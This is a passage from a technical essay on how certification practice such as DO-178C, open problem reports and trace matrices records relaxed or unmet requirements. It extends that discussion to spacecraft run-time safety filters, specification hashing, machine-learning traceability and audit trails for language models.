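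| Soft assertions | Weights, or a default weight of 1 | `sat`, with the total penalty on request | Each broken clause, by how much, all weights |
| Minimum-violation planning | Priority order of the rules | The trajectory | Cost under each rule, the order, best rejected plan |
| Specification repair | Engineer, or a tool's suggestion | Changed text, if under version control | Counter-strategy, rejected repairs, who accepted, monitoring of new assumptions |
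| `sorry`, `Admitted`, `assume`, axioms | Proof author | Text in the source; a warning in some cases | Audit output for each top-level result, full theorem text, build command |
| Added hypothesis or precondition | Proof author | Only the text of the theorem or contract | Comparison with the approved requirement |
| Bounded unwinding | Bound and options | "Successful", or a failed unwinding assertion | Bound, options, version |
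| Timeout counted as a pass | Build script | A pass in the build log | The solver's actual answer and its time limit |
| Penalty-based training | Cost function, budget, weight λ | Configuration and average-cost curve, if kept | Original requirement, discount, history of λ, worst run |

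## What does certified avionics practice record when a requirement is not met?

Few of the traces that solvers and provers leave by default identify a person who accepted the result. Civil aviation has long dealt with this problem. An aircraft maker can get approval for software that fails one of its own requirements if the maker records the failure, classifies it by the harm it could do, and discloses it. Most of the paperwork for this comes from one standard, DO-178C.

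### DO-178C and its software levels

RTCA, an American standards organisation, approved DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the same text as ED-12C. The standard isn't law, and an applicant can propose another method. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recognises it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software meets the airworthiness rules. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), uses the same words. Under the American circular, an applicant who chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects.

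The standard sets objectives, and how many of them apply depends on the software level. Engineers assign the level according to the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft.

| Worst effect of a malfunction | Software level | Number of objectives | How many need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | E | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 |
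| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 |

Independence means that someone other than an item's author verifies it. It is required at Levels A and B when checking that detailed requirements comply with the broader ones above them, so an engineer can't loosen a requirement and then approve the result alone.

Under DO-178C, a team first turns the system requirements into high-level software requirements, which describe what the software must do. It then develops these into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructs the argument that the standard leaves implicit. At Level D, the main argument is that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements and that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements.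 Level C adds the low-level requirements and the source code. The study also found that in many places neither DO-178C nor its supporting documents explain why a given set of objectives is enough. An engineer who misses one objective therefore can't look up how much assurance is lost.

### Trace data

In DO-178C, "trace data" means the recorded links between these items. The links run from system requirements through both tiers to the source code, and from requirements to test cases, test procedures and results. A reader must be able to follow them in both directions.

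Suppose that the drone with the motor-current requirement goes through certification and that part of its monitor's trace matrix looks like this:

| High-level requirement | Low-level requirement | Source code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: raise an alarm within one second when the motor current breaks its rule | L1: compare each reading with 20 A and time the excess | `check_current()` | T1, passed |
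| H2: write every alarm to the flight log | L2: append the alarm and its time to the log | none | none |
| H3: treat a reading older than five seconds as a fault | L3: compare each reading's time with the clock | `check_age()` | none |
| none | none | `mute_after_takeoff()` | none |

Reading from left to right, a reviewer finds that H2 has no code and H3 has code but no test. The reviewer then reads from right to left and finds a function that traces to no requirement. This function silences the alarm for the first 30 seconds of flight, because the motors draw heavy current at take-off and the alarm kept distracting the test crew. H1 allows no such exception, so the function is a relaxation, and the team has to remove it or get H1 changed.

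The function stands out in the matrix only because nobody linked it to anything. If a programmer had entered it beside H1, the row with the empty cells would have disappeared, and the link would have looked reasonable because both concern the same alarm. The matrix also does not show whether the linked items agree. If `check_current()` compared readings with 25 amperes, the first row would look the same, and T1 would catch the error only if it used a current between 20 and 25 amperes.

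DO-178C has objectives for two other weak points in a specification pipeline. One is the settings file, which the standard calls a parameter data item. Its values change the software's behaviour without changing the code, and someone has to show that the file is correct and complete. A technician who typed 25 into the monitor's settings would therefore be changing an item that needs its own verification.

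The other is the formal clause. Teams that use proofs in place of some tests also apply a supplement, DO-333. AdaCore's *Summary of contributions to DO-178C/ED-12C objectives* lists "Requirements formalization is correct" among the supplement's objectives. A successful proof doesn't satisfy that objective, so somebody has to compare the clause with the requirement it came from.

### Derived requirements

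Some requirements have no parent for a good reason. Suppose the drone's current sensor is noisy, so a designer adds a low-level requirement to average five readings and compare the average with the limit. No high-level requirement mentions averaging. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, meaning one that the software developers produce and that either doesn't trace directly to a higher-level requirement or specifies behaviour beyond it. The team marks it as derived to explain the empty parent cell, and records why the requirement exists.

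The team then has to send it to the system safety assessment, a separate process in which engineers work out how failures could endanger the aircraft. With a reading every two seconds, the average covers about ten seconds of flight, so a sudden rise in current shows up late. The software designer may not know how much battery reserve that delay uses up, but the safety engineers can calculate it.

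Holloway and Graydon show why this step matters. The objectives of DO-178C establish that software meets its requirements, but certification requires the software to be safe. Meeting the requirements makes software safe only if they contain everything that safety demands. The safety engineers can judge that for the requirements they allocated to the software, but they have never seen the ones that developers added later. Developers must send these derived requirements back so that the safety engineers can judge them too. For high-level requirements, this duty applies even at Level D.

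Many of the choices that determine which requirement a solver relaxes could follow the same route. No customer's requirement includes a penalty weight of 1,000 or a rule that comfort ranks below clearance. A team that recorded these as derived requirements would send them to the people who assess hazards. But the developers decide what to label as derived. If the designer traces the averaging rule to H1 as an ordinary refinement, the rule goes through routine review and may never reach the safety engineers.

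### Baselines, problem reports and archives

A trace link is little use unless the reader knows which version of each item it connects. Configuration management supplies that information. Its central idea is the baseline, an approved, recorded state of one or more items that serves as the reference for later work. Developers can change a baseline only through change control, in which someone reviews, approves and records the change.

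Holloway and Graydon give a reason for each part of the system. If items lack unambiguous labels, nobody can tell which version a piece of evidence concerns. Problem reports keep known faults from being overlooked. Archives let a team retrieve and investigate any past version. The team must also control its development tools, because two versions of a compiler can produce slightly different executable code from the same source.

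EASA's software guidance includes a checklist for analysing the impact of a change. The analysis starts from the released baseline, lists the problem reports that the change will correct, and then covers any changes to tools, processes, the processor, configuration data and requirements. A team that followed this checklist for a specification pipeline would have to analyse a solver or prover upgrade even if every requirement stayed the same.

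DO-178C has two control categories for records, and only the stricter one requires baselines and formal change review. The Software Accomplishment Summary, the applicant's closing account of the project, is in the stricter category, and problem reports are in the lighter one. Both categories require protection against unauthorised changes. Holloway and Graydon found a small inconsistency at Level C, where one of the standard's tables assigns trace data to a lighter category than another table does. They suggest applying the stricter one throughout.

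### One unmet requirement on its way to approval

Suppose that late in the project, tests with heavy data bus traffic show H1's alarm arriving three seconds late, and a fix would take six months. The relevant guidance is the FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), also known as AC 20-189, and its nearly identical European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020). Neither is mandatory. Both cover classification, assessment, disposition and reporting in paragraphs 6.1 to 6.4.

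The team first writes a problem report. A report can pass through four states: recorded, classified, resolved and closed. It is resolved once the team has corrected or fully mitigated the problem and verified the result, and closed once a formal review has confirmed the resolution. EASA's guidance describes a documented authorisation for closure, such as sign-off by a change control board. Any report that isn't closed at the time of approval counts as an open problem report, even if the fault is gone.

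Each open report then gets one class, the highest that applies:

- **Significant** covers problems that may lead to a Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic failure condition, or that may affect compliance with the operating rules.
- **Functional** covers other actual or potential effects on a function.
- **Process** covers breaches of the development process that can't affect safety or function.
- **Life-cycle data** covers deficiencies in the project's documents and other data that none of the classes above applies to.

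The late alarm affects a function, so it is at least Functional. Whether it is Significant depends on the aircraft, and a supplier that makes only the monitor may not know enough to decide. In that case, paragraph 6.1.4 tells the supplier to choose Significant. In EASA's example, a loss of thrust counts as a minor effect for the engine but may be much more severe for the aircraft. The supplier also can't take credit for a mitigation that the aircraft maker controls, such as a battery gauge in the cockpit, until it has validated that mitigation with the maker.

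The Process class needs care in proof-based pipelines. EASA's guidance rules it out for a requirement that "was not completely verified due to a process deficiency", because the effect on safety remains unknown. If a build script counted a prover's timeout as a pass, for example, H1 would not have been fully checked, and the report would move up to Functional or Significant even though the error was in the process.

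A review board typically then assesses the report. The board looks for the underlying technical cause, any limits on how the aircraft may operate, and connections with other open reports. Connections matter because a late alarm and an inaccurate battery gauge might each be tolerable alone but dangerous together. Under paragraph 6.3, the applicant should resolve a Significant problem before approval unless there is a sufficient mitigation or justification. Here the aircraft maker might restrict flights to lighter winds and argue that a three-second delay then uses very little charge. If the argument holds, the report can stay open.

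The applicant then discloses the problem in a summary report. For each open problem report, the summary lists the affected item, a description that the people affected can understand, the conditions under which the problem occurs, and its class. For a Significant or Functional problem, it also includes the mitigations or justifications and any restrictions. The applicant can assemble the summary from existing documents, including the Software Accomplishment Summary, which lists unresolved problem reports.

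The authority has a limited role in handling open problems. Under both texts, the applicant provides the summary report to the authority "upon request", and deciding what to do about a problem only "may involve" coordination with it. The authority normally receives the list of open problems in the Software Accomplishment Summary, which section 9.3 of DO-178C requires applicants to submit. It then decides whether to approve the product with those problems disclosed, and the guidance does not call for a separate ruling on each one. The FAA's software circular also allows for projects in which the agency chooses not to take part in certification liaison. The applicant can then treat the liaison objectives as satisfied once it has produced the specified documents. EASA's version has no equivalent sentence.

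Of the four questions for a relaxation record, an open problem report answers those about the mechanism and the affected version well, but those about the requirement and the authority less well. The minimum contents include no field for the requirement's identifier, although a good description would supply it, or for the name of the person who agreed to leave the problem open. Paragraph 7.1 of the FAA's text makes the applicant responsible for the overall process, but the applicant is normally a company. The same paragraph in EASA's published text only repeats the list of stakeholder levels, apparently because of an editing error.

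If an applicant wants to reuse the drone's monitor in another project after its first approval, the FAA and EASA expect the applicant to examine the monitor's open problem reports and plan a fix for any that could affect safety in the new installation.

### When the unmet requirement is a regulation

H1 belongs to the drone maker's own specification. Aviation uses different procedures when an applicant departs from DO-178C or when the aircraft doesn't comply with an airworthiness regulation.

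| What the applicant does not meet | Usual record | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement in its own specification | Open problem report | The applicant, subject to approval of the product |
| An objective of DO-178C | Proposal for an alternative means of compliance | The authority |
| An airworthiness regulation | Equivalent-level-of-safety finding, or exemption | The authority |

Suppose a regulation required a separate warning light for each motor, and the drone's maker wanted to put all the warnings on one screen. Under section 21.21 of the US certification rules, the FAA can find that other features of the design compensate for the non-compliance and provide an equivalent level of safety. If the maker can't show that, it can petition for an exemption from the rule, but it must explain why the exemption would be in the public interest and wouldn't harm safety. In both procedures,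 the authority makes a specific decision about a named rule, so an investigator gets a clearer record of who accepted what than from an open problem report.

EASA's guidance on problem reports also uses the phrase "equivalent level of safety", but in a different sense, for the standard that an applicant's alternative method has to reach. The applicant still complies with the regulation and has only replaced the recommended way of showing compliance. An investigator who finds the phrase in a certification file should check which meaning applies.

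### How complete real trace links are

All of this depends on links that engineers enter and maintain, often by hand, and the published evidence on their quality is discouraging. *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mäder, Jones and colleagues, 2013) examined the trace information in ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration, and found nine widespread problems that made it harder for regulators to evaluate the products' safety in good time.

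*Mind the Gap* (Rempel, Mäder and colleagues, 2014) checked traceability in seven safety-critical systems against their safety guidelines, and none fully conformed. The method models the item types each guideline calls for and the links it requires between them, then compares real project data with the model to find missing paths, redundant links and inconsistencies. Seven systems are too few to estimate a failure rate for certified avionics, and a system could fall short by one missing link or by thousands. Still, an investigator shouldn't assume that a trace matrix is complete because the guideline required it to be.

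Two other studies suggest that the links are worth the effort. In *Do Developers Benefit from Requirements Traceability When Evolving and Maintaining a Software System?*, Mäder and Egyed (2015) gave 71 participants maintenance tasks, half of them with trace links and half without. With the links, participants worked 24 per cent faster on average and produced 50 per cent more correct solutions. In *Preventing Defects*, Rempel and Mäder (2017) studied 24 open-source projects and found lower defect rates in those with more complete traces. That result is a correlation, and careful teams may produce both better links and better code. None of these studies tested whether a link connects a requirement to something equally strict, which matters most for relaxed requirements.

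### Where tracing fails for machine learning

Suppose the drone also carries a neural network that detects other aircraft in camera images, with a requirement to recognise a small aeroplane at one kilometre in rain. Training adjusts millions of weights together until the network's answers are good enough on the training images. No particular weight implements the rain requirement, and most weights contribute to many answers. The team can link the requirement to the whole file of weights, but every other requirement would have the same link. The matrix would have no empty cells, and a reviewer would learn nothing from it.

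Tracing the links backwards, from code to requirements, fails too. In ordinary software, `mute_after_takeoff()` stands out because it is a separate function with no requirement. If the network has learned to ignore aircraft near the edge of the picture, there is no separate line of code to trace for that behaviour. Test coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests execute, doesn't help either. The program that runs the network performs the same multiplications for every image, so a single test image can execute almost all of it.

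A team could classify the weights as a parameter data item and verify them as it would a settings file. A reviewer can verify the 20-ampere limit this way by comparing the number with the approved text, but no approved text specifies that a certain weight should be 0.0173.

How much this matters depends on the software level. Level D requires neither low-level requirements nor tracing of source code, so a team can in principle test a network directly against its high-level requirements. The difficulty becomes serious at Level C, where the applicant has to trace source code to low-level requirements. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues first argued that their system, a network that detects and classifies airport signs, could comply at Level D. In the case study *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), they used two redundant networks of dissimilar design and data management techniques specific to machine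 learning to reach Level C. The second network reduces reliance on either one, but it doesn't make the weights of either one traceable.

Another proposed substitute links requirements to data instead of weights. The team tags every image with properties such as distance, weather and light, and links the rain requirement to the training and test images tagged "rain". This restores some of the old checks. A requirement with no matching images is unsupported, much like H2 with no code, and images that match no requirement need an explanation. The team can also report the network's accuracy separately for each tag, so good results in sunshine don't hide poor ones in rain.

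These links are weaker than links to code because they show only that the network had examples to learn from, not that it learned the right thing. They also leave an easy way to relax a requirement. Suppose a network must recognise 95 per cent of rain images but recognises only 900 of 1,000. If someone removes 60 of the 100 images it missed, calling them "poor quality", the score rises to 900 out of 940, or 95.7 per cent. The trace links and the text of the requirement stay the same. To detect the change, an investigator would need both versions of the test set and the reason for each deletion. Dataset versions therefore belong in the baseline, along with the training code and the weights.

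EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, a concept paper from 2024, proposes "learning assurance", a set of objectives covering the operating conditions, data, training process and verification of the trained model. The paper applies to systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. SAE International and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Aviation authorities would still need to recognise the standard for it to gain the status that DO-178C has through FAA and EASA guidance.

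### An honest applicant and an outside reader

The practice assumes that the applicant wants to find its own mistakes. Holloway and Graydon make part of this explicit in their reconstruction. They had to assume that the records have the qualities DO-178C describes, such as being complete, consistent and unambiguous, because no objective in the standard requires anyone to demonstrate those qualities directly.

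The security measures mostly protect against accidents and outsiders. For software that technicians load into an aircraft in the field, the FAA's circular calls for protection against "corruption or partial loading". A simple checksum can detect a damaged file, but someone who alters the file on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match. Archives must be protected from unauthorised change, but this doesn't stop the configuration manager, who is authorised to change them. After a crash, the manager could open the old report on the late alarm and add a wind restriction that nobody had imposed at the time. DO-178C doesn't require the hashes or digital signatures that would expose the edit, and an ordinary database might keep no trace of it.

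The best protection in current practice is a copy held by someone else. If the authority received the Software Accomplishment Summary before the crash, an investigator can compare it with the manager's archive and see that the restriction is missing. This works only for what the applicant submitted. The full problem report, the board's minutes and the test results usually stay with the applicant unless the authority asks for them, and it can ask only about what it has reason to suspect. This problem became notorious after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. If the team never reported the late alarm, it will not appear in either the archive or the authority's copy.

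## What must a record of a relaxed requirement contain?

An aviation problem report describes a fault that engineers found before approval and had months to discuss, but a run-time filter can relax a requirement within a second, while nobody is watching, and do it again a minute later. Its record therefore needs two kinds of entry. Engineers write the first when they allow a requirement to be relaxed, and the system writes the second each time it relaxes the requirement. A published spacecraft simulation supplies much of the content for both.

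### Six constraints on a small satellite

*Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation of a satellite, about the size of a large shoebox, that turns to keep other spacecraft in view. Its inspection sensor, antenna and solar panel are on different faces, so pointing one at its target can turn the others away from theirs. A main controller proposes a command every second, and a safety filter of the kind described earlier corrects it when necessary.

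The satellite has six constraints, which come from the concerns of satellite operators:

- **Sun exclusion:** the sensor must point at least 40 degrees away from the Sun, which could blind it.
- **Communication:** the antenna must point within 90 degrees of the direction to Earth.
- **Temperature:** one side of the satellite must stay at or below 10°C.
- **Battery:** the stored energy must not fall below 1 kilojoule.
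- **Actuator use:** commands must stay within the range that the reaction wheels, the spinning masses that turn the satellite, can deliver.
- **Gentle manoeuvring:** the satellite's rotation, its angular acceleration and the speed of its wheels each have a maximum.

In early tests, the communication constraint was the most restrictive, and the satellite violated it most often. Satellites communicate with ground stations only in scheduled windows, so McQuinn and colleagues reasoned that the antenna didn't always need to face the Earth. They added a slack variable to that constraint and left the others hard.

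The first test ran the filter with a main controller designed to be aggressive. Without the filter, the satellite exceeded its rotation limit within seconds of each new order. Its battery fell below the minimum after about 400 seconds and never recovered. With the filter, the satellite met every constraint except the one on communication, which it violated slightly.

They then ran 5,000 simulations of 2,000 seconds each, from random starting conditions and with no commands from the main controller. The success rate was 98.32 per cent, so 84 runs failed. Converted from the published percentages, 43 of these broke the sun-exclusion constraint, 40 broke the speed limit of one particular wheel and 32 let the battery run too low. More than half broke several constraints at once. The breakdown omits communication because the analysis never counts that constraint as violated. In one run that McQuinn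 and colleagues present as a pass, the antenna turns too far from the Earth at about 1,100 seconds.

They repeated that run from the same starting conditions, but with the slack on the sun-exclusion constraint. This time, according to their text, the sensor pointed too close to the Sun at about 1,800 seconds and the antenna stayed within range. The six requirements were also unchanged, so the position of the slack determined which one was violated. Moving the slack may have replaced one violation with several, because the caption to the plots also lists communication and battery charge as violated.

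Sometimes the solver found no solution even with the slack. In that case the simulation passed the main controller's command to the satellite unfiltered.

McQuinn and colleagues disclose all of this, which is enough for a simulation that tests a method. An operator using the same filter on a real satellite would have to log more. After a lost contact or a damaged sensor, an investigator would need to know how far the satellite turned and for how long, who had agreed to relax the communication requirement first, and which limits the filter had loaded that day.

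### The design-time record

The first record documents the permission. The table fills it in for the communication constraint, with invented values marked as illustrative.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | PERM-7 | Illustrative |
| Requirement | COMM-1: "The spacecraft shall maintain attitude requirements for communication with the ground station" | Text published, identifier illustrative |
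| Formal clause | Antenna within 90 degrees of the direction to Earth, at all times | Published |
| Mechanism | Slack variable with a squared penalty on this constraint only | Published |
| Parameters | Penalty weight 10<sup>12</sup> | Published as an example of a suitable value |
| Largest relaxation allowed | 30 degrees beyond the limit, for 120 seconds, with no communication window open | Illustrative |
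| Reason | Broken most often in early tests; no need to face the Earth all the time | Published |
| Alternative considered | Slack on sun exclusion; rejected because it could damage the sensor | Test published, rejection illustrative |
| Authority | Mission safety lead, decision 2026-014 | Illustrative |
| Specification version | `7c1e…` | Illustrative |
| Affected claims | 98.32 per cent success in 5,000 runs, with communication never counted and no active main controller | Published |
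| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or any change of specification version | Illustrative |

The record must contain both the requirement's approved text and its formal clause because the two can differ. In their abstract, McQuinn and colleagues describe a satellite that keeps its antenna in position "during scheduled communication windows". Neither their "shall" sentence nor their formula mentions windows, and the formula applies at every moment. If the approved text covers only the windows, the clause is stricter than the text, and turning the antenna away between windows doesn't relax the approved requirement. If the text means "always", every such turn is a relaxation. An investigator couldn't tell which case applied from an identifier alone.

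The reason field contains two arguments. The first is that the constraint is often broken in tests, which shows that it is hard to meet but not that breaking it is safe. The second, based on the scheduled windows, is about harm and holds only while no window is open. Engineers should record the two separately. Otherwise, a later team could copy the first argument to another constraint where the second doesn't hold. The team might be tempted to do this with sun exclusion, since it was the constraint most often broken in the failed runs.

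In the published formula, the slack has a penalty but no upper limit, so the filter doesn't enforce the 30 degrees or the 120 seconds. The safety lead agreed to those figures, but the agreement has no practical effect unless a separate monitor compares them with what the satellite does.

Engineers tend to leave out the field for affected claims because the claims are in other documents. McQuinn and colleagues state in their results that the analysis doesn't count communication, but they conclude that the filter enforced "all constraints simultaneously for almost all test points". Someone who copied that conclusion into a safety case would lose the exception. If a team also stopped counting sun exclusion, up to 35 of the 84 failed runs could become passes, because 35 broke only one constraint. The success rate could then rise to 99.02 per cent with no change in how any satellite moved. The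 record should therefore list every test result and proof that relied on the requirement, with the scoring rule for each. It should also note that the 5,000 runs had no active main controller, unlike a satellite in service.

The expiry date should end the permission to use the slack but leave the mechanism in place. If the slack switched off at expiry, the filter would have no solution in some situations where it had one before, and it would pass unfiltered commands to the satellite, suspending every constraint it enforces in order to protect one. If the satellite uses the slack after the expiry date, the log should mark the use as unauthorised and someone should have to review it.

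### The run-time record

The second record documents a single use. All values in the next table are illustrative. The first event is based on the run where the antenna turned too far at about 1,100 seconds, and the second is a solver failure.

| Field | Slack used | Solver failed |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement affected | COMM-1 | Every constraint the filter enforces |
| Duration | Slack in use from 1,096 to 1,104 s; antenna out of range from 1,099 to 1,121 s | 1,542 to 1,545 s |
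| Size | Antenna at most 97 degrees from Earth, 7 over the limit | One wheel at most 591 rad/s, 15 over the limit |
| Trigger | No command met every constraint; conflict with the rotation limit | No solution, even with slack |
| Command sent | Changed by the filter | The main controller's, unchanged |
| Communication window | Closed | Closed |
| Permission | PERM-7 | None |
| Specification version loaded | `7c1e…` | `7c1e…` |

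The first event has two durations because the slack and the antenna's angle measure different things. The filter in effect limits how fast the antenna may approach 90 degrees, rather than the angle itself, and this rule becomes stricter as the antenna gets closer. Slack loosens the rule, so the satellite can use slack while the antenna is still in range. Once the antenna is out of range, the rule requires the satellite to turn back fast enough, and the satellite can do so without slack before the antenna is back in range. A log of slack values alone would show eight seconds of relaxation, although the antenna was out of range for 22 seconds.

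The logger also has to interpret the slack correctly. In the formula that McQuinn and colleagues print, a negative slack loosens the constraint and a positive one tightens it, so a program that searched the log for positive values would find no relaxed constraints. Squared penalties also produce slacks too small to matter, so engineers have to choose a threshold for opening an event and include it in the specification version.

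The trigger is the hardest field to fill in. McQuinn and colleagues had the complete simulation but still wrote that the communication requirement was relaxed "likely due to prioritizing the angular velocity constraints". To establish the cause, someone has to solve the same step again with every constraint hard, confirm that no command satisfies them all, and extract the set of constraints that conflict.

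Engineers can do this work on the ground instead of the satellite doing it in orbit. They can replay any step if they have the exact specification version and the numbers logged at that step. The study describes the satellite's state with 19 numbers. The proposed command and the final command take three each, and the slack and the solver's status take one each. At eight bytes per number, that makes 216 bytes per second, or roughly 19 megabytes a day. A satellite with a slow radio link could keep the full data for the minutes around each event and only a summary of the rest.

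### When a failed filter looks like an idle one

The solver failure would be almost invisible without a deliberate effort to expose it. McQuinn and colleagues built their simulation on a software framework from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) describes the framework's standard interface, in which the filter receives the proposed command and the system's state and returns a safe command.

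Suppose an engineer attaches a logger to that interface. The filter returns the proposed command unchanged if the command is already safe, but also if the solver fails and the fallback rule passes the command through. The log entries are identical in both cases, so the logger needs the solver's status from inside the filter to distinguish them.

The framework also lets engineers place several filters in a row, each with a higher priority than the one before. A later filter can overwrite an earlier one's correction, and a log of the final command doesn't show which requirement the earlier filter was protecting, so each filter needs its own entry.

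The published breakdown of the 84 failed runs is by constraint and doesn't separate solver failures from other failures, a distinction that is very important for a deployed system. PERM-7 covers slack on one constraint but not a rule that suspends the filter, which is also a relaxation under the definition used here. That rule needs its own design-time record, with a separate reason and authority. Until someone writes that record, the rule's "permission" entry should be "none".

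### Linking use to permission

The run-time record can be short because it refers to the design-time record for everything that doesn't change. In the example, PERM-7 links an event in orbit to the approved text, the reason and the person who agreed. *Anumati* (2026), a consent model for software agents that act on behalf of others, uses the same structure. Each run-time event refers to a consent record, which refers to one version of a policy document and includes that version's hash, a short fingerprint of the text. A reader can then trace an action to the clause that governed it, even if the link to the document has stopped working.

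When both records have a fixed format, a program can check each event against its permission. It can check that the permission is still valid, that the antenna stayed within the agreed 30 degrees and 120 seconds, and that no communication window was open. The first event in the table passes these checks. If a window had been open, the same seven degrees would have exceeded what the safety lead accepted.

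The link also lets the team compare a permission with how it is used. Suppose the safety lead signed PERM-7 expecting the satellite to use the slack a few times a month, and the log shows 40 uses a day. Each use may be within its limits, but the reason for the permission no longer matches how the satellite behaves. The team should find that out before it renews the permission. If there are no events, either the satellite never needed the slack or the logger doesn't work, and a deliberate test before launch can show which.

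In some designs, engineers can't name in advance the requirement that will be relaxed. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) describes a fleet of crewless boats that have to keep apart. Wind and currents can push boats together in ways the model doesn't predict, and then there may be no command that satisfies every constraint. The software adds slack only to the constraints that make the problem unsolvable, and these depend on where the boats are. A permission for this fleet could cover a class of constraints, such as the minimum distance between any two boats, and set a smaller distance that they must still keep. The run-time record then has to identify the two boats, because no earlier document does.

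### Why a document number is not enough

Both records contain a specification version, and a document number such as "Attitude Safety Requirements, issue 3" is not enough for that field, though most organisations would be inclined to enter one. In the spacecraft study, moving the slack from communication to sun exclusion changes which requirement is relaxed but doesn't change any of the six requirements, so both satellites would have the same issue number.

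Numbers in a document can also differ from the numbers in the software. McQuinn and colleagues print a rotation limit of 1 degree per second, and they chose random starting conditions that broke no constraint. Yet the run they present as a pass starts with the satellite rotating at 1.16 degrees per second about one axis. A later study with some of the same researchers, *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024), gives a limit of 2 degrees per second. If the earlier simulation also used 2, the starting rotation was allowed and the printed limit is a misprint, but if it used 1, the run began outside its limits. The published text doesn't show which limit the simulation used, but a copy of the settings the software loaded would.

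Even a correctly copied setting can mislead someone who doesn't know the software. Dunlap and colleagues tell users to give a large slack weight to constraints that may be relaxed, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) repeats that advice for the same type of filter. For constraints that must never be relaxed, Dunlap and colleagues set the weight to zero. In their printed formula, however, a weight of zero removes the penalty for violating the constraint. The software may treat zero as an instruction to leave out the slack. An investigator who found "weight: 0" in a log would need the exact version of the code to know whether the constraint had been strictly enforced or had had no effect.

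A better identifier comes from the content itself. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. The team hashes each part of the specification, lists those hashes in one file, and hashes the list. The result identifies the whole. In this example, all the hashes are illustrative and shortened:

| Part of the specification | Slack on communication | Slack on sun exclusion |
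|---|---|---|
| Approved text of the six requirements | `4e9a…` | `4e9a…` |
| Formal clauses and numerical limits | `b07d…` | `b07d…` |
| Slack placement, weights, logging threshold | `19c2…` | `e835…` |
| Solver and its version, tolerances, rule on failure | `60fa…` | `60fa…` |
| Model of the satellite, time step | `a514…` | `a514…` |
| Filter code and compiler version | `33d8…` | `33d8…` |
| **Whole specification** | `7c1e…` | `d2b4…` |

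The last row shows that the two satellites flew under different specifications. The rows above it show where the specifications differ, so an investigator can see that the approved text stayed the same while its enforcement changed. A single hash of everything would show only that something was different.

Before hashing each part, the team has to put it into a canonical form, with a fixed order, a fixed character encoding and one way of writing numbers. Otherwise, `1e12` and `1000000000000` would produce different hashes for the same weight, and engineers would soon learn to ignore the mismatches. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which proposes a ledger for public participation in AI governance, applies the same step to the ledger's entries and calls for strict versioning of the datasets and models they refer to.

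Hashes have limits that affect how a team should use them:

- A hash shows that two versions differ, but not which is stricter. Someone still has to compare the files, so the team must archive them along with the hashes.
- The hash of a file in the archive doesn't show what the satellite was running. The filter should compute the hash from the settings it has actually loaded and write it into each run-time record.
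- Some controllers accept new limits while they operate, as MATLAB's does. Each of those changes creates a new specification version and needs an entry of its own.

### What ARIA plans and what exists

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme wants to build much of this into the tools engineers use to write specifications. In her thesis, Ammann describes a database that would store specifications, programs and proofs as structured objects instead of text files. Engineers and AI agents could branch and merge them as programmers do with code. When two edits conflicted, the database would identify the constraint that the merge violated, whereas today's tools show which lines of text differ. It would also keep abandoned branches in a specification's history.

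For relaxed requirements, that history could be the most useful part. A team that tried adding slack to the sun-exclusion requirement, then abandoned the idea, would have a record of the attempt without having to write one. The thesis also aims to let people inspect where particular choices and changes came from.

With the planned "proof-aware writes", the database could refuse any new entry that lacks a valid proof. It would still accept an entry with a valid proof about a weakened specification, unless someone had added a rule that compares the new specification with the approved one.

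All of this is still planned. Ammann calls the database's features "high-level desiderata" and says the programme aims to deliver the formal languages underneath it. As of May 2026, ARIA had allocated all the money for the tools, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. According to the thesis, the ingredients, such as version control, distributed databases and proof assistants, have each matured separately. The programme's success depends on whether developers can now combine them for AI agents.

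A team that needs specification versions today can put its files in version control and generate the list of hashes with a short script. This identifies each version but doesn't solve a problem that Ammann raises about trust between organisations. A regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question "and not some other system". A hash computed by the running filter gives the regulator some evidence of this, provided the regulator trusts the filter to compute it correctly.

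### What an audit trail for language models covers

Developers of language models have a similar problem with approvals and waivers, and *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a format for recording them. The paper starts from cases such as a bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was answering, with which prompts and settings, and who had approved it. That information is often scattered across configuration files, build logs and emails.

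In this design, software components write an event for each relevant occurrence, such as a training run, a deployment or a changed setting. People add three other kinds of event. An `Approval` records a decision to go ahead, a `RiskWaiver` records a departure from the standard controls within stated limits of time or scope, and an `Attestation` records a statement, for example that an evaluation was complete. Each includes the person responsible, the reason, what the decision applies to, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

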